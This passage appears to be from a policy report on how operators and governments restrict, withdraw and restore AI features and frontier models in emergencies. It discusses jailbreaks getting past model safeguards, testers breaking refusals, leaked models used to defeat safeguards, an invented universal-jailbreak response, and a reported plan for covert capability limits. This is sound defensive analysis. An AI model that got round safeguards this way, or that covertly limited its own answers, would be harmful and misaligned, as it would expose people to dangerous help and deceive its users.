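Before lifting a restriction, an operator usually wants to know that its repair works. Its own staff may test only for the fault they have just fixed, as OpenAI seems to have done in July 2026 when it restarted its hacking tests within two days of closing the holes its agents had used. Outside testers are more likely to test for other faults. A US government centre reviewed Fable 5's new safeguards before that model returned. Such a review adds delay, though, and would be excessive for a small feature.

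Other restrictions should never end. WhatsApp kept its forwarding limits, and Facebook permanently stopped recommending political groups. A permanent restriction is reasonable if the cause of the abuse is lasting and harmless users lose little. But a measure may also become permanent because nobody gets round to removing it, without the testing and debate an ordinary product change would get.

The American stock market's circuit breaker is a good model. The 2012 rules were officially a pilot for almost ten years. To make them permanent, the NYSE had to publish a proposal with a study of the March 2020 halts, and the SEC had to explain in writing why it agreed. The public could comment, although no one did. The exchanges must now take part in regular tests, analyse any halt within six months and review the rules whenever the market falls by more than 5%. An operator could complete a much shorter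 version of this process in a few weeks.

### Exit criteria for a disabled feature

Suppose an AI assistant can send emails from a user's account, and criminals begin using it to send messages that trick people into revealing their passwords. Normally about 20 in every 100,000 email requests are harmful, and the operator disables the feature when the rate passes 200. While the feature is off, people still ask the assistant to send emails, and a classifier can count the harmful requests among them. Counting the harmful emails sent would be useless, because none go out.

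The operator might set these exit criteria on the day it disables the feature (all the numbers are illustrative):

1. Harmful requests stay below 50 per 100,000 for three days in a row.
2. Testers from outside the product team try the criminals' method and variations on it 200 times, and succeed no more than twice.
3. The repaired feature blocks fewer than 0.5% of harmless emails.
4. Staff have shown in a drill that they can disable the feature again within ten minutes.
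5. The feature returns to 5% of users for two days, then to 25% for two days, then to everyone. If the harmful rate in the restored group passes 50 per 100,000, staff disable it again.
6. If the feature is still off after 21 days, a named executive must renew the restriction in writing, with reasons, or propose a permanent change through the normal process.

Suppose the operator disables the feature on a Monday. The rate is below 50 on Thursday and Friday but rises to 70 on Saturday, so the three-day count restarts and ends the following Tuesday. Meanwhile, the testers get through eight times out of 200. Engineers retrain the filter, and that Thursday the testers succeed once. If the filter and the drill also pass, the first 5% of users get the feature back on Friday, and everyone has it by the next Tuesday, 15 days after the operator disabled it.

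The first stage has to be large enough to reveal a problem. With two million email requests a day, 5% of users would make about 100,000, and the operator would expect about 20 of those to be harmful. Fifty harmful requests would be very unlikely to occur by chance. A service a hundred times smaller would get only 1,000 requests from the same share of users, and a single harmful one would exceed the limit. That service would need to start with more users or monitor them for longer.

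Criminals may also try to get into the first group. If the operator picks accounts at random, someone who opens 100 accounts will almost certainly have at least one in the 5%. The operator should therefore choose the first groups only from accounts that existed before the incident, and give the feature back to newer accounts last.

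## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI models?

Scam emails sent through an AI assistant depend on volume to do harm, as rumours on WhatsApp did, so an operator that cuts the number of messages by 90% probably prevents much of the harm. The same cut may not stop someone who wants help making a dangerous virus, because that person needs a good answer only once.

| | Social platform | Frontier model on the company's servers | Does the platform lesson hold? |
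|---|---|---|---|
| How harm grows | Mostly with the number of people reached | With volume for scams and fake images; one answer may be enough for a weapon | Only where volume matters |
| Undoing it | The operator can delete copies on its own service | Nobody can take back an answer | No, the operator has to block it beforehand |
| Who depends on the service | Users, publishers, public services | Also other companies' products, and cloud companies that resell the model | Yes, but an outage reaches further |
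| Effect on defenders | They may lose a way to warn people | They may lose a tool for repairing the damage | Partly |
| Where abusers can go | Other sites, often with smaller audiences | Rival models, sometimes with the same abilities | Partly |
| Time to react | Usually hours | Sometimes minutes, if agents are doing the work | Only with automatic controls |
| Theft | A thief who copies the software does not get the audience | A thief who copies the model gets all its abilities | No |

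### When one answer is enough

Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt to get past a model's safeguards has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n. An attacker who makes 500 attempts a day will almost certainly succeed on the first day. If the operator throttles the attacker to 50 attempts a day, the chance of success that day falls to about 40%, but after ten days the attacker has made 500 attempts anyway. Throttling therefore helps only if the operator uses the delay to find the attacker or repair the safeguard.

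O'Brien and colleagues argue that a filter should be able to stop an answer such as a pathogen design automatically, since the damage may be done once the text reaches the user. If the user has already circulated the design, banning the account will not contain it. Restricting the model can still keep the next person from getting a similar design.

Plenty of AI misuse does depend on volume, though. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 sent it a huge number of requests, and Grok's users made thousands of images an hour. Rate limits and account bans should work about as well against this kind of misuse as they do on social platforms.

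### Who else loses the model

Other companies build products on frontier models, so withdrawing one can break services whose users have never heard of it. Cloud companies that resell a model may also run copies on their own machines. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a record of who has access, who holds a full copy and where each copy runs. Without such a record, a developer could announce a withdrawal while a partner's servers kept answering requests.

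Customers can prepare too. *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), describes an electricity company that uses a vendor's AI assistant to plan maintenance and help operators. It recommends giving such systems narrow permissions, requiring human approval for risky actions and keeping a way to roll back. Its main concern is unsafe advice, but the same precautions would help if the vendor withdrew the model overnight.

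A restriction can also hinder the people repairing the damage, as when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attack left more than 17,000 log entries. The company ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days and kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. Hugging Face advises others to test and set up such a model before they need it, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

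Withdrawing a model also achieves less if attackers can switch to a rival. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking skills of open-weight models with those of closed models, whose files the developer keeps private. It found that the best recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

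The gap between models can still be large on the tasks that matter most. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to NIST. Withdrawing one of those American models would have deprived attackers of much more capability than withdrawing a model about as good as Kimi K3.

David Sacks defended the order against Fable 5 in June. In July he wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The two positions are compatible if Fable's full abilities went well beyond those of any Chinese model. But his July argument also supports Anthropic's defence in June that other public models could do everything Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do.

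### Faster than a person can respond

In the fastest recent break-ins, attackers took a median of 72 minutes from first access to stealing data, about four times faster than before, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2026). If an alert takes 20 minutes to reach staff and they use the full half hour that OpenAI's rule allows, they have 22 minutes left to stop the theft. The intruders at Hugging Face worked over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

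It is safer to limit in advance what agents can do without approval. An agent that cannot reach the internet or use a customer's passwords does less damage while staff work out what is happening. Gekker and colleagues report that the expert ranking in *AI Security Priorities* placed better permission systems for agents third in importance among possible security projects.

### Why nobody can withdraw an open-weight model

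An open-weight model is a set of files that people run on their own machines, so their requests never reach the developer. The developer can delete the files from its website, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) contrasts this with a hosted model, where the developer can monitor use and can update, restrict or withdraw the model.

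A developer can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can undo this with further training. Often users don't need to retrain the model. UK AISI reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, and that testers easily got past those refusals. The institute describes the release of a dangerous open-weight model as a "persistent and irreversible risk".

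Theft has much the same effect on a closed model, though at first only the thief may have a copy. *Deployment corrections* describes a scenario in which attackers use a leaked model to defeat another company's safeguards, and that company has to withdraw its own model. The company whose model was stolen can warn likely victims but cannot switch off the stolen copy. This is a good reason to spend heavily on preventing theft. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important security project.

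### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Nobody can recall open weights, so the developer has to impose any restriction before releasing them. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in its own apps in October 2026. It said it would release the full weights by 4 November.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the training data and to security exercises later in training. It removed both for the open release but kept general programming tasks.

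Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
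| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model can still exploit most of the flaws in the test. But Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep its open weights from pushing hacking ability beyond what was already available. The cuts brought K3.1 Pro's score on this test below that of DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have beaten. An attacker therefore gains little from K3.1 Pro that DeepSeek's model does not already offer.

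This approach is weak because it lets the least careful developer set the standard. If DeepSeek releases a model that is better at hacking next month, Moonshot can release one that is equally capable and still meet its own rule. The comparison also comes from Moonshot's in-house test. Outsiders can now test the released model, but they do not have the version without the cuts.

Still, this is a useful experiment, and few companies publish anything like it. According to UK AISI, the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models are careful selection of training data and audits in which the auditors have full access to the model. An audit would have been especially valuable here, since auditors could have tested both versions before anyone downloaded either.

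### The case for open weights

People can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and pay only for the computing power. Researchers can study them in ways that closed models don't allow, and UK AISI uses them for some of its own safety work. Users also know that nobody can change or withdraw the model they rely on. That would matter to a British hospital that lost Fable 5 in June because of an American order. Having no way to shut these models off is dangerous in an emergency, but it also protects users from anyone who would misuse the power to do so.

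Defenders benefit too, as Hugging Face did. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot.

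Papadatos has the better argument about the most capable models, because a hospital needs time to repair its systems whichever tools it has. Moonshot's position partly allows for this. According to Maier, the company thinks hacking ability should spread gradually, and says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Such a delay helps if defenders can use the closed models in the meantime, but much less if the safeguards on those models block their requests.

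### Finer levers than total withdrawal

A company that hosts its model can restrict part of it, as long as it has built the controls.

| Lever | What happens in an emergency | Closest real use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified-user tiers | Approved organisations keep access that others lose | Mythos 5 returned first to listed US organisations | Attackers may steal an approved account; small organisations may not qualify |
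| Fallback to a weaker model | Users get a less capable answer | Anthropic does this with requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag | The weaker model may give the same harmful help |
| Separate switches for each capability | The operator restricts biology and leaves programming alone | Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards separately | It fails if the classifier cannot recognise the subject |
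| Limits on agents' tools | The agent can write text but not browse or run code | Anthropic turned off live internet access in its own tests | Customers' automated work stops |

Most of these examples are standing safeguards or internal controls, so they are only indirect evidence of how the levers would perform in an emergency. Mythos 5 is the best evidence, because the list of approved organisations let the government ease its restriction before it was ready to restore access for everyone. Anthropic had said at launch that it would soon widen access through a larger programme for trusted users. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first, after a government request.

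An operator should have at least one control based on who is asking and one based on what they ask, because the two fail in different ways. An anonymous user with a good jailbreak can hide the subject of a request from a classifier, but still fails a check for approved hospitals. If someone steals a hospital's account, they pass the identity check, but a classifier can still block their requests.

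### Have governments and companies rehearsed?

Governments have held several tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented crisis. SecurityWeek reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a four-hour one in June 2024 with more than 50 AI experts. The exercise was about a cyberattack involving an AI system, so it tested how organisations share information more than how a company would restrict its model.

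*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes more relevant exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. At first, the ministers could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but that no longer helped in the second half, after a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

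Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that players in earlier American exercises also wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis.

These exercises are good at exposing confusion about who decides, but they cannot show whether a switch works or whether a customer's product falls back to another model. A company could test this by moving a small share of its traffic to an older model for an hour on a quiet night.

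### A universal jailbreak on a Friday evening

Imagine a company that serves a frontier model to the public, to businesses and through two cloud companies. It has separate classifiers for biology and hacking, an older model to fall back on and a list of verified organisations. At 6 pm on a Friday, a researcher privately reports a universal jailbreak, with three examples. (The company and all the numbers are invented.)

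| Time | What staff know | Decision and lever | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 pm | One credible report | Page the response team, try to reproduce the jailbreak and tighten both classifiers | Whether it works beyond the three examples |
| Friday, 9 pm | It works on 17 of 20 test requests, and the tightened classifiers miss most of them | Move all unverified users to the older model, including those who come through the clouds; take internet access away from everyone's agents | Whether the older model is safe, and who else has the jailbreak |
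| Saturday, 6 am | The older model gives no dangerous help in tests; logs show that 14 accounts used the jailbreak, the earliest six days ago | Keep the fallback, suspend the accounts, preserve the records and tell officials | What the 14 users did with the answers, and whether the search missed others |
| Saturday, 6 pm | Somebody has published the jailbreak | Keep the restriction and warn other AI companies and likely targets | How many people have copied it, and whether it works on rival models |
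| Sunday, 6 pm | A new classifier stops 98% of variations but blocks 1.5% of harmless requests | Wait another day while outside testers attack the new classifier | Whether it stops variations that nobody has tried |
| Monday, 6 pm | Outside testers succeed in 3 of 400 attempts on hacking and 1 of 400 on biology | Return the model to 5% of long-standing accounts, but keep it from answering biology questions for another week | Whether another way through exists, and what the 14 users learned |

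The hardest decision comes at 9 pm on Friday. Sending only the biology and hacking questions to the older model would disrupt far fewer people, but it would not work because the classifiers miss many of those questions when someone uses the jailbreak. The company therefore needs a measure that doesn't depend on reading the request.

The decision would be reasonable even if a disaster were very unlikely. If a night on the older model costs customers and the company $3 million, and a successful biological attack would do $10 billion of damage, the restriction is worth it if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than 0.03 percentage points. Staff could not estimate such a small probability with any confidence, but they could see that the answers included dangerous biology and that the restriction would be easy to reverse in the morning.

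The right response to a jailbreak would be milder if other public models already gave every answer it unlocked. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, recommends judging a jailbreak partly by what it unlocks and how many people can use it. Its proposed responses range from repairing the safeguard, through limiting access to verified users, to cutting off public access. It also recommends asking whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks by agents. The answer can change quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agents' longer tasks within days. It also broke GPT-5.5's safeguards within six hours.

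It would be a bad idea for staff to leave the 14 accounts open on Saturday morning and watch them, because the next answer might be the one that causes harm. O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes do take this approach.

Officials would probably arrive too late for the first decision but in time for the later ones. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on an online forum, suggests that technical experts diagnose the problem on the second day while officials decide which trade-offs society should accept. It also recommends stating the uncertainty in each report. This is good advice, because if Saturday's briefing includes only the fact that 14 people used the jailbreak, officials may think the company has found everyone.

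By Monday evening the company is starting to restore the model, but it can't take back the answers the 14 users got before Friday. While the weekend's work protected people from later misuse, only better monitoring during the previous six days could have prevented the earlier misuse.

### Too easy to use, or too slow?

A quick, well-tested way to withdraw a model is also easy to misuse, because officials will find it easier to demand a withdrawal once every company has such a method. Spencer Fane criticises the June order against Fable 5 for its lack of formal process or notice to customers.

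More targeted controls could make this worse in one respect, because they are harder to notice than a shutdown like Fable's. If a government persuaded a company to send questions about one political scandal to a weaker model, few people would notice. Companies can also be careless with such controls. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic abandoned a plan to limit some AI research requests without telling users once researchers accused it of "secret sabotage".

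The opposite worry is that nobody will use the switch in time. Shamir and colleagues note that in the European exercises, acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. Companies have similar reasons to hesitate, and their safety frameworks make it easy to do so. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response.

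When the harm is irreversible, hesitating is more dangerous than imposing a mistaken restriction, because a company can lift the restriction later but cannot recall a pathogen. This supports a low threshold for short restrictions against a few dangers that everyone has agreed on in advance. It does not support a low threshold for restricting political speech, because a few days of silence before an election could also do irreversible harm.

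Operators and governments also have a practical reason to use emergency restrictions sparingly. Each restriction that customers consider arbitrary gives them another reason to move to an open-weight model, which nobody will be able to restrict in a real emergency.
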